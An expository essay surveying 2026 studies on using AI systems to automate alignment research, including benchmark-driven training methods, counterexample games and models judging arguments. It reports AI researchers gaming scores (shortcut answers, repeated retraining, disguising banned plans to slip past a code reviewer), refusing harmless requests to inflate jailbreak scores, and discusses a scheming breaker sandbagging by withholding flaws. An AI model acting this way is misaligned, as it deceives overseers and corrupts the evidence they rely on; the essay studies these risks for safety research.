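People still have to check that the definitions in the Lean file match what mathematicians mean by a smooth four-dimensional sphere. This is a much smaller job than checking the whole proof, and mathematicians had agreed on those definitions long before the AI started. Cryptographers had likewise agreed on what counts as breaking a signature scheme before Claude looked at HAWK. Alignment breakers have no such agreement about when a model "knows better" than its answer.

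### Breaking a character specification

Alignment researchers can have a machine check results if they replace the missing definition with an automatic score. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this for character specifications, which are written principles about how a model should behave. It used 12 principles from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, including one that the assistant shouldn't encourage illegal behaviour.

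Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Fixed lists of test prompts are too short to reveal rare failures, while automated attacks often produce strange prompts that no real user would type. Rahn and colleagues instead searched for *categories* of ordinary requests, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. Their search works like this:

1. One model proposes a category.
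2. A second model writes varied, realistic requests that belong to it.
3. The model under test answers them.
4. A third model, trained to recognise violations of a particular principle, scores each answer, and the category's score combines these.
5. The search uses the scores to find worse categories.

Another model identifies requests that openly ask for bad behaviour, so that the search favours surprising failures.

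Rahn and colleagues tested seven models. With the same number of requests, their search found categories with more serious violations than random sampling did. When asked about the future of technology, one model predicted that AI would rule humanity. Such answers were much more likely when the question was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. Another model suggested "Wine and Whine: Advanced Venting Techniques" when a user asked for funny names for college courses for women.

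Demski advises breakers to look for counterexamples that rule out many similar proposals at once. Similarly, a category of requests that cause a failure is more useful than a single prompt, because developers can expect other requests of the same kind to cause the same failure.

However, the search looks for answers that the scoring model rates as violations, and some of those ratings could be wrong. In these examples, people can read the answers and see that something is wrong with them. They couldn't do that for a violation they had no way to recognise, such as an undetectable theft from the vault.

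### An AI builder with a score to improve

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 acted as builders. They worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI more capable than they are.

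Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap between the two models a training method closes. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from the true answers. If the strong model gets 75% after learning from the weak model, the method has closed 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of an AI researcher could propose their own ideas, run experiments, submit methods to a server for scoring and read one another's findings. After five more days, and 800 hours of work in total, they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

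The copies made much more progress when Anthropic gave each a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas but still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

The best method, developed on chat tasks, also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on its own model Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautioned that this was an early trial of a single idea, but noted that AI researchers tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

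They also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics tasks, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the strong model choose it without using the weak model. On the coding tasks, where the strong model had to judge whether a program was correct, one ran the program on some tests and read off the answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

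Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report of the experiment, that automating this kind of research is already practical. Anthropic emphasised that it had chosen the problem because it has "a single, objective measure of success", which most alignment problems lack. It also suggested that if AI systems can test enough ideas cheaply, the volume of tests may make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. The main difficulty for researchers would then be evaluating ideas, not coming up with them.

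### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used many scores instead of one. They chose ten ways in which models misbehave and defined each one narrowly enough to measure with public benchmarks.

| Alignment failure | What counted as the failure |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer to agree with the user |
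| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction that someone has planted in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Acting covertly or harmfully to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
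| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what the model writes about them |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and received a score. They saw one another's results and could reuse one another's code. The rules barred them from training on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model, and a separate copy of Claude read each method's code before it ran.

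Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method closed. They combined these shares using the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers), so a method has to improve every benchmark to score well. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is only 43%. If the method did nothing for the third benchmark, the geometric mean would be zero.

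The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI researchers never saw. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They usually improved the models' results on Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and another rates the responses.

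Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the AI systems' best method beat the best human idea, and the systems took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On deception, their best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human proposals.

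The comparison favours the AI researchers in two ways. The people never saw a score, so they had to get their method right the first time, while the AI researchers could revise theirs after every test. The AI figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

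In a fairer test of whether the human ideas were useful, the AI researchers started 30 further runs with a human idea, which they could revise or eventually drop. They did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Even when each of the five copies on a team started from a different human idea, within about 20 attempts their methods became about as similar to one another as those within other teams.

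Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a model close to the frontier, an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and Petri scored the results. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The best attempt used about 2,400 training examples. This makes it less likely that such methods work only on small models, but the audit covered just the ten chosen failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

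### Good scores without the intended result

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods from the August study and confirmed that the AI researchers had cheated in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases, an AI researcher retrained the same model, hoping for a luckier score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten identical attempts will typically be about three points above the average. In ten cases, they copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight they tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three among methods for the same failure, and none was the method that Chen and colleagues reported.

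That is a small amount of cheating, but the figure includes only what the reviewer caught. Anthropic thinks it probably caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues add that their AI researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Even without cheating, a method can score well on one benchmark and fail to improve the model more generally. To see why they needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues had a team work on prompt injection using only one. The team's winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks that also test resistance to planted instructions, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other.

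For jailbreaks, the easiest way to score well is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request. ARC's "get what you train for" approach looks for this kind of failure by having the breaker imagine a model that optimises exactly what the training measures. Chen and colleagues expected it, so they added a check on how many harmless requests the model still answered. On one benchmark, methods that failed this check had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

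The check worked because Chen and colleagues had anticipated this failure, effectively playing the breaker against their own benchmarks before the AI researchers started.

Their check on general abilities, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, was weaker. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them, though Anthropic's summary says that the methods didn't degrade the models' capabilities. These drops passed the check because its tests were small and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. According to the full report, the check ruled out a collapse in the models' abilities but didn't establish that they were unchanged.

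Improving a benchmark score may also stop helping past some point. In Petri's audits for deception, where 10 is the worst score, the untrained model averaged 7.5. A method from the middle of the benchmark rankings reduced this to 5.4, while the top-ranked method reduced it only to 5.7. Results for prompt injection were similar, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, too few to show that this plateau is real.

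The deception benchmark also replaces the concept that made ELK so difficult, what a model "knows", with the model's answer to a neutral question. A model counts as lying if it contradicts that answer under pressure. This is a sensible test for a model that answers honestly when not under pressure. But a human simulator would say that the diamond is in the vault both times, so it would pass even if the predictor had inferred that the diamond was gone.

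One of the human researchers noticed a related problem while designing a training method against deception. If training makes a model vague even when someone asks it neutrally, the model states fewer beliefs that it could contradict, so it can look safer while becoming less honest. The proposal therefore included a check that the model didn't hedge more after training.

New or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves AI researchers without a score to improve. Some will have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a test for them, but could become dangerous in more capable models. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that people can already measure, and name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is much harder to supervise.

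## AI systems as builder or breaker when the verdict needs judgement

Someone has to judge whether a story about a future AI is a valid counterexample to an alignment proposal, because no benchmark can settle it. AI systems that play builder or breaker in these cases have no reliable score to improve, and the judge may be wrong.

The experiment closest to builder–breaker search used definitions instead of alignment proposals. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play a game in which one player defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first player repairs the definition.

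### Attacking and repairing definitions

The philosopher Drucker wrote a simple starting definition for each of 20 everyday concepts, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for a friend. In each round, one model described a realistic situation that the current definition would misclassify, and another model revised the definition. The second model had instructions not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

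Drucker and Mahowald ran two versions. In the first, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds, six times for each concept. In the second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In half of the games in each version, the models could see every earlier counterexample and repair, but this didn't seem to help.

Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge. A counterexample was valid if it showed that the definition was too broad or too narrow, and invalid if the definition already gave the right answer or the situation was confusing or unrealistic. To check the judge, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from early rounds of Opus's games against itself. The five people accepted 32% of them on average, while Opus accepted 60%.

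The five people gave 300 verdicts in total, and Opus disagreed with 108 of them. In 96 of those cases, Opus accepted a counterexample that the person had rejected. People agreed with about 90% of Opus's rejections but only about 47% of its acceptances.

Opus and the five people agreed on some cases. One definition described a game as an activity done for fun, and everyone accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying it. Another required neighbours to live in "close proximity", and the breaker described a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. Everyone rejected this counterexample because two miles can be close in the countryside. Opus and most of the people disagreed about children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it as a game that the definition had missed, citing psychologists and game theorists, but four of the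 five people said it wasn't a game.

The people also disagreed with each other, with any two giving the same verdict on between 57% and 78% of the counterexamples. Two people who each accepted 32% of the counterexamples at random would agree on about 56%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people, and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and each person. Opus therefore agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other, but it was much more lenient.

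### What happened over many rounds

The breaker's success rate fell as the games went on, even by the lenient judge's standards.

| Counterexamples that Opus 4.5 judged valid | Opus 4.5 against itself, 10 rounds | Three models taking turns, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 69% | 48% |
| Late rounds | 17–30% (rounds 6–10) | 9% (round 50) |
| Average over the game | 36% | 21% |

Drucker and Mahowald treat these rates as upper limits on what people would accept.

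The falling rate seems to be at most partly a result of better definitions having fewer flaws to find. In the 50-round games, Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose modestly for two rounds and then stopped improving. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and its rating for conciseness fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. The definitions increasingly resembled lists of special cases, despite the instructions.

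If most objections are invalid, the builder is repairing flaws that don't exist. In the games that Opus played against itself, some definitions also returned to earlier versions. For example, Opus added and dropped the requirement that an expert understand principles, beyond having knowledge, about four times in each game. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid varied a lot between concepts, and the differences were fairly consistent from one game to the next. It was 55% for definitions of "neighbour" but only 12% for definitions of "mistake".

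Newer models have replaced all four in the study. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, dates Claude Opus 4.6 to February 2026, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro to April, and Claude Fable 5 to June. The results therefore don't show how well the best current models would play. Drucker and Mahowald also didn't have people play the same game for the same number of rounds. Philosophers have improved some definitions over decades, but in an afternoon they might do no better than the models.

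### From definitions to alignment proposals

Everyday concepts make the judge's job easier. Any fluent speaker can decide whether poker is a game, but few people can decide whether training would produce a human simulator. If a judge accepts too many bad counterexamples about games and neighbours, we have reason to check its verdicts on harder questions. The builder's repairs also matter, because a builder can go on adding an exception for each new counterexample without ever changing the idea that led to it.

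A definition has to match people's use of a word exactly, so it fails if it includes too much or too little. Some philosophers, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, have argued that "game" can't be defined this way because games have only overlapping similarities. If they are right, no builder could have succeeded in defining it. An alignment proposal, by contrast, needs to describe only one safe way of building an AI that works and isn't too expensive, so a builder can give up on whole categories of methods without losing.

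The breaker's job is different too. A counterexample to a definition needs a situation and a verdict about it, but one to an alignment proposal also needs an argument that the proposed training could produce the bad system. That argument may involve neural networks, probability and how much computation something takes. The study contains no evidence on whether models are better or worse at that reasoning than at judging what counts as a neighbour.

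### Carlsmith's argument about conceptual research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more general reason to expect difficulty. He thinks the main obstacle to automating a kind of research is often evaluating the work. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI on that judgement, or at least keep adjusting the AI until its work improves. If they can't, the AI may learn to produce whatever appeals to their biases, or they may not know what to make of its work.

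He distinguishes research by how people evaluate it:

- In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear measurement improved. The earlier experiments in which Claude raised scores on alignment benchmarks are of this kind.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics here, because mathematicians are good at checking proofs.
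- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about the work, and never get to see the answer before they have to judge it. His examples include philosophy and forecasting the long-term future.

Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check it, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He does count ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge.

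People have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual questions, where disagreements persist for generations. Carlsmith allowed that philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about its conclusions. He also thought that the best models of early 2025 were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. Conceptual work might be easier to automate in one respect, since nobody has to wait for laboratory results. He still worried most about evaluation failures on conceptual questions.

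He proposes automating the checkable research first. Companies could then use a huge amount of automated experimental work to improve how they evaluate everything else. For example, AI researchers could test debate by having one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, then measuring how often a judge who doesn't know the answer beforehand picks the true one. They could study how an AI trained on easy problems behaves on harder ones that people can still check, as evidence of how it would behave on problems that people can't check. They could also develop better tools for inspecting what goes on inside a model.

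This would be circular if automating the experimental work already required major conceptual advances. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't, just as building an AI that can do physics doesn't require doing much physics. He admits that arguing that such an AI is safe is partly conceptual work, since it requires combining many kinds of evidence into one assessment.

In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader pointed out that normal science also involves conceptual work, so companies will have a commercial reason to make AI good at it. Carlsmith agreed about conceptual *thinking*. But an idea in an experimental field eventually leads to something people can measure, even if they have to interpret the results. A story about how a future AI would fake a video of a diamond may not lead to any measurement before developers have to act on it.

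### Is the checkable research really checkable?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that judgement calls are also common in experimental alignment work. Testing a model for misbehaviour seems a clear task, but an AI doing it must still choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model did. Someone must then decide what the combined results imply about the next model, which depends on how far the results are likely to share the same errors.

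They argue that even an AI that isn't deliberately sabotaging the research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, because training on people's approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

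Scientists in other fields also make mistakes of judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment researchers won't have time to correct such mistakes, since a wrong assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system.

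This objection weakens Carlsmith's plan without defeating it. Experiments still give reviewers more to check than stories do, and he agrees that combining the evidence takes judgement. The two sides differ mainly over how many of the judgement calls people could get right. The objection is weaker against using AI as a breaker. A bad objection to a proposal on paper wastes some time, and is dangerous only if it leads people to discard a good method. The other danger is that people take the AI's failure to find a flaw as permission to deploy.

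### How well models judge arguments

Researchers can measure some of this using arguments that experts have already rated. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) collects short texts that defend a position, and critiques of those texts, on topics including AI safety, ethics, decision theory and politics. Experts rated each critique for how central its target was, how strongly it attacked that target, how much of it was correct, and how good it was overall.

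One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique, that the first premise already contains an "ought", is mistaken because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it even if no one had any moral obligations. A better critique is that the second premise already makes a moral claim, because it implies that her moral beliefs are true.

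The experts gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. The critique is short and confident, and it correctly concludes that the argument fails, but the reason it gives is wrong. Cooper and colleagues also found critiques in which a model seemed to make a correct point by accident, then gave an example showing that it hadn't understood the point.

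On 209 critiques that two experts had both rated, the second expert's ratings differed from the first's by 0.139 on average, on a scale that combined the separate scores. Ratings by GPT-5, the best model in the study, differed by 0.208. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments.

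Six of the experts independently rated some or all of 52 critiques, and often disagreed. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, and ended up within 0.3 of each other on nearly all the critiques they had disagreed about. In one case, experts with opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed about how strong the critique was. This supports an assumption behind builder–breaker search, that players can agree about an objection without agreeing about the whole subject. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how intuitively compelling a thought experiment was.

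By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two smaller tests, one of whether a model's opinions are logically consistent and one of reasoning about decision theory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect model would score about 91, because the experts' ratings are noisy. The best scores have risen at a steady rate since late 2024.

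Epoch AI's score for each model on the ratings test is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is about 85, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching it in about a year. A model that reached it could substitute for an expert's rating about as well as another expert could. This would be valuable for judging a breaker's objections, but the headline score combines all topics and doesn't show how a model does on AI safety.

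### How well models judge research proposals

Alignment researchers also have to decide which proposals are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict these decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

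Researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after it, both close to chance. For judgements they felt strongly confident about, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would choose the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 chose it 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance, some below it. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points, so the exact ranking means little.

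Claude Opus 5 had the best score for conceptual reasoning but was among the models near chance at choosing between two proposals. Rating how well an argument attacks a stated position is apparently a different skill from making that choice, at least for current models. Some mistakes came from the order in which the proposals appeared. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their performance by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one.

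Researchers said which of these experiment proposals they preferred, not which would fail. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can tell if a research plan is sound, which is closer to the breaker's task. They took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a major machine learning conference, leaving out the results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the conference reviewers' scores, then asked 12 models to judge which proposals were sound.

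With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average. With a prompt telling them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 20% of the unsound proposals but only 36% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected everything. If 20% of proposals were sound, as in the earlier detection-rate example, a proposal that passed the ordinary prompt would have about a 24% chance of being sound, and one that passed the strict prompt about 31%. Changing the prompt mostly made the models more or less negative, without making them much better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

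The reviewers had seen the papers' results and the models hadn't, so Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. This evidence isn't specific to alignment, but an unsound experiment is usually easier to recognise than an unsound plan for controlling a future AI.

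*LLMs as Judges* (2025) examined how well models review assurance cases, which include safety cases. The models found inconsistencies and some unsupported claims, but missed others. Every model also invented problems or details, whichever way the researchers prompted it.

| What the models judged | Who supplied the standard | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 counterexamples to definitions | Five people with philosophical training | Opus 4.5 accepted 60%, people 32% |
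| Critiques of positions, including some on AI safety | Experts who rated each critique | GPT-5 was further from the experts than they were from each other |
| 92 pairs of AI safety proposals | AI safety researchers | Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, researchers an estimated 77% |
| 1,099 machine learning proposals | Conference reviewers, and other researchers for 327 of them | Models approved 74% of unsound proposals, or 20% with a strict prompt that also rejected most sound ones |

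These studies measure skills that an AI breaker or judge would need. None had a model look for counterexamples to an alignment proposal, such as an ELK strategy, and then had experts decide which were valid.

### Objections that sound good

An AI breaker can produce thousands of objections, most of which may be invalid in ways that are tedious to spot. The Aunt Dahlia critique is a two-sentence example, but an objection to an alignment proposal could run to several pages, with one unjustified step about what training would produce. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if a company trains the breaker on people's approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people overlook.

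Human judges are the obvious remedy, but their time is limited. The results from the definition game suggest that Opus could save some of it by filtering out bad objections. If people had read only the counterexamples that Opus accepted, they would have had 40% fewer to read and would have missed about one in eight of those they would have accepted. Opus would therefore have worked quite well as a filter, but people would still have needed to check the counterexamples it accepted, because many were bad. Anyone who wanted to do this with alignment proposals would have to measure the rates again.

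People can also use models to extend their own judgement. Cooper and colleagues had one model write a new argument against a position, and gave a second model experts' ratings of existing arguments against the same position. They report that the second model rated the new argument fairly accurately. If many breakers are attacking a proposal, experts might rate the first few objections carefully and let a model rate the rest by comparison. This would work less well for objections unlike the first few, which are the ones the builder most needs to hear.

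Human judges disagree too, but discussion can help. It brought the experts who rated critiques closer to agreement. Among the researchers who chose between proposals, agreement was higher after discussion only for judgements they felt very confident about. In the ELK game, the builder's right to ask for more detail helps in a similar way, because a breaker with a real counterexample should be able to supply it. But a model can always produce more text, so the judge has to check that the new details answer the builder's question.

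### Blind spots shared by builder, breaker and judge

If copies of one model propose a strategy, attack it and judge the attack, they may all miss the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more prone to this than human research, because the copies share parameters and training. People who base a safety assessment on many agreeing reports could easily mistake those reports for independent evidence.

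The natural remedy is to use different models. In the definition game, the mixed team did worse than Opus 4.5 playing against itself, but this isn't a fair test of the idea, for three reasons:

- The mixed team included two older and weaker models. Drucker and Mahowald chose its members to represent different companies, not to match Opus in ability.
- The mixed team played for 50 rounds and Opus for ten. Valid counterexamples became rarer in later rounds, which pulled down the mixed team's average. This doesn't explain its lower score in the very first round, when both faced the same definitions.
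- Opus judged both teams, and may have found arguments from its own copies more convincing. The people rated only counterexamples from Opus, so nobody checked whether it was equally generous to the others.

A second breaker is useful if it finds flaws that the first one misses, even if most of its objections are bad, so the share of valid counterexamples isn't the most important measure. A fairer experiment would give equally capable models from different companies the same number of rounds, have people judge the results, and count the valid counterexamples that only one model found.

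Models from different companies may still miss the same flaws in a proposal, because they learn from much of the same text and may have picked up the same assumptions about alignment from the same few authors. People who learned from those authors would be imperfect judges for the same reason.

### A breaker that keeps a flaw to itself

The failures so far are honest mistakes. An AI breaker could also find a real flaw and choose not to report it, for example because the flaw would let a later AI escape its developers' control. Carlsmith uses "schemer" for an AI that deliberately undermines people to gain power, and "sandbagging" for an AI intentionally doing worse than it can. He thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, but wasn't confident about later ones.

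Good evaluation gives some protection against bad work, but much less against withheld work. People can check a counterexample, which can be valid whatever the breaker's motives, but they have nothing to check if the breaker reports that it found none. An untrusted AI can therefore help people reject proposals if they check its objections, but its failure to report a counterexample is poor evidence that a proposal works.

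Researchers could plant known flaws in proposals and measure how many an AI breaker detects, as they could with human breakers. This would make it more informative when the AI breaker reports no flaws. Carlsmith suggests a related experiment for testing human judges, in which researchers would write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who can't see what is wrong with them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people find the mistake.

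If a breaker finds 40 of the 50 flaws that researchers planted, its detection rate for such flaws is probably between 67% and 89%. The researchers also need to know how often it objects to sound proposals, since a model that rejects everything would find all 50. Nobody has an ELK strategy that they know to be sound, so researchers could instead give the breaker two versions of a strategy, one that a particular counterexample defeats and one repaired to block that counterexample. A breaker that raises the same objection to both isn't responding to the repair.

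Planted flaws are a weaker test of a scheming breaker than of an honest one. A schemer could report the planted flaws and keep quiet about a real one that serves its purposes, particularly if it can tell which proposals are tests. Researchers can make this strategy harder by mixing planted flaws into ordinary work and having other models attack the same proposals. If another model finds a serious flaw that the first should easily have found, researchers can investigate why the first didn't report it.

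Carlsmith describes three ways to get useful research despite the possibility of scheming. The first capable AI researchers may turn out not to be schemers. If they are, developers might detect and prevent the scheming. Failing that, developers might try to get good work from schemers under tight restrictions, which he thinks should frighten us. This last option relies heavily on checking the work, so he is more hopeful about using it for experiments than for conceptual research. A breaker's task is closer to conceptual research and so harder to entrust to a schemer, even though a single counterexample can be easy to check.

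### Why not replay the ELK rounds?

The ELK rounds look like a ready-made test, because people already know what a good answer is at each step. Researchers could give a model the builder's first strategy and see whether it finds the human simulator, then give it the next strategy, and so on.

But Christiano and colleagues published their report in December 2021, and ARC published further counterexamples during the contest. Models trained on the public internet have very probably seen them, along with years of discussion, so a model that replies with the human simulator may be remembering the answer. Changing the diamond to a painting wouldn't fix this, because the model could recognise the structure of the problem. Drucker and Mahowald mention a milder version of this difficulty, in which models may write good definitions of lying, consent and knowledge partly because philosophers have written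 so much about them.

A failure would be more informative than a success, because a success could come from either discovery or memory. If a model has read the answer and still can't apply it when someone changes the details, it probably couldn't have discovered the answer by itself.

Carlsmith suggests keeping some research out of an AI's training data and then testing whether people can use the AI to reproduce it. For the ELK rounds, this would mean training a new model only on text from before December 2021. That would be expensive, and a model trained on less text might fail for unrelated reasons.

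Using unpublished proposals would take fewer resources. Researchers could write new proposals, find counterexamples to them and keep both private. They would then ask several models to attack the proposals, mix the models' objections with their own, and have experts judge whether each objection is valid without knowing its source. The experts would also have to judge any counterexample the researchers had missed, since finding those is the main reason for wanting an AI breaker.
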